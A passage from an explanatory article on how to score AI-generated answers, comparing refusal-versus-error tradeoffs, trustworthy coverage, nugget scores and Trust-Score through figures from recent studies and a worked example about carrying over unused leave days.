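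How useful it is to decline a question also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Cheng and colleagues describe another test, FACTS Search, in which models use a web search tool to answer difficult questions that do have answers.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |

Grok 4 ranks higher by accuracy because it gives about two more correct answers per hundred questions, but it also gives about nine more wrong ones. If a refusal does the reader no harm, Grok 4 is the better choice only when the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one (2.1/9.4 ≈ 0.22). Ranking models by accuracy alone effectively treats wrong answers as no more harmful than refusals.

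### Multiplying support by recall

*Trustworthy coverage*, the main measure in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, a study from July 2026, combines support with a check on which sources the answer cites:

trustworthy coverage = (supported cited claims / all cited claims) × (gold sources cited / all gold sources).

The gold sources are the documents a good answer should cite. The study took them from the reference lists of 63 research papers. Each paper's title and abstract became a research question, and the papers it cited, 17.7 on average, became the gold sources. This saves a lot of labelling, but authors also cite papers out of habit and leave out good ones.

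Entailment models made all the support judgments. The main checker and a second one agreed on 74.9% of claims (κ = 0.50), but nobody compared either with human readers on this material. The first factor also leaves out uncited sentences, which made up more than half the text in every main setup.

A system can raise the second factor by citing more documents. Trustworthy coverage doesn't penalize extra citations, although the July study reports precision separately. According to the study, the idea of combining faithfulness with recall comes from Guan (2026), whose *Attributable by Construction* concerns summaries of several documents. Guan guards against over-citing by reporting precision next to recall, and also compares the results with a control that adds a second document to every citation, whether or not it supports the claim.

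### How the designs rank the leave answers

The employee asked how many unused days carry over and what they must do. A current list of vital nuggets would have two entries: up to ten days carry over, and the manager must approve by 15 December. The only gold source would be P2, the 2026 handbook. The table assumes every judge decides correctly. It leaves out Trust-Score's refusal part because all four answers attempt a question that the passages can answer.

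| Design | A: current rule, correct citations | B: old rule | C: history of the policy | D: current rule, wrong and missing citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Nugget score | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| Trust-Score: correctness, citations | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Trustworthy coverage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four designs rank A above C, which the citation and faithfulness scores could not do. FACTS Grounding still passes B, because B addresses the question and agrees with a handbook in the prompt. The other three mark B down only because someone used the current rule to prepare their nuggets, correct answer and gold source. If these had come from the 2024 handbook, B would get full marks on all three designs and A would score lower. If a model drafted the nuggets from every relevant document, it might include both rules, and A and B would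 then tie at 2/4.

The designs score D differently. Its nugget score equals A's, which is right for an employee who acts on the answer without checking. Trustworthy coverage gives D the same score as C, although D contains the rule the employee needs. With equal weights for correctness and citations, Trust-Score would also give D the same score as B and C.

Trustworthy coverage counts sources instead of facts, so an answer can omit a fact without lowering its score. An answer that gave only the ten-day limit and cited P2 would score 1, but its nugget score would be 1/2.

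### What a single number hides

Two systems can have the same combined score but need different fixes. In the July 2026 study, one setup gave the model the gold papers but showed it only 400 characters of each, and scored 0.367 on faithfulness and 0.625 on recall. Another setup showed the model 1,500 characters of papers that the system had found itself, and scored 0.581 on faithfulness and 0.396 on recall. Their combined scores, called trustworthy coverage, were almost identical at 0.225 and 0.222. The first setup needs to show the model more of each paper, and the second needs a better search.

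Multiplying two scores can also make a large change look small. When a program removed claims that failed a support check, faithfulness rose from 0.437 to 0.689 and recall fell from 0.385 to 0.267, so their product, trustworthy coverage, rose only from 0.168 to 0.184. The study concludes that none of its three repair methods beat the original draft, although all three scored slightly higher. Readers who mainly want to avoid unsupported claims might well prefer the repaired version.

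All-or-nothing rules have the same problem. In the FACTS test on questions about images, a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts no known facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy (46.1% and 44.1%), but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 57.3%). Publishing each part next to the total, as Cheng and colleagues do for this test, solves the problem without any extra measurement.

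### Whose needs the list describes

Separate figures do not help if the list of needed facts is wrong for the reader. Whoever marks a nugget as vital has to imagine someone asking the question. Assessors in the 2024 TREC test marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 72.5% of its own across all the questions, so the assessors and the model differ in the reader they assume. An employee with three unused days needs the deadline more than the ten-day limit. A manager may need to know how to record an approval, which is on neither list.

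For the 2025 test, the organisers could not easily obtain long, realistic requests, so they used an automated process to combine related search queries into first-person paragraphs. Language models then drafted the subtopics, and people reviewed them. Systems can compete fairly on these requests, but no user wrote them, so there is no one to ask whether an answer met the need behind a request.

The four designs also score only the text of the answer. Answer A gets full marks on all of them, but it doesn't help an employee who reads it on 16 December, when it is too late, or one who already has approval. Another employee may misread "up to ten days" as a promise. The human judgments behind these scores come from people who assessed the text but whose own leave was not at stake. Only a decision trial could show whether a higher combined score leads to better decisions.
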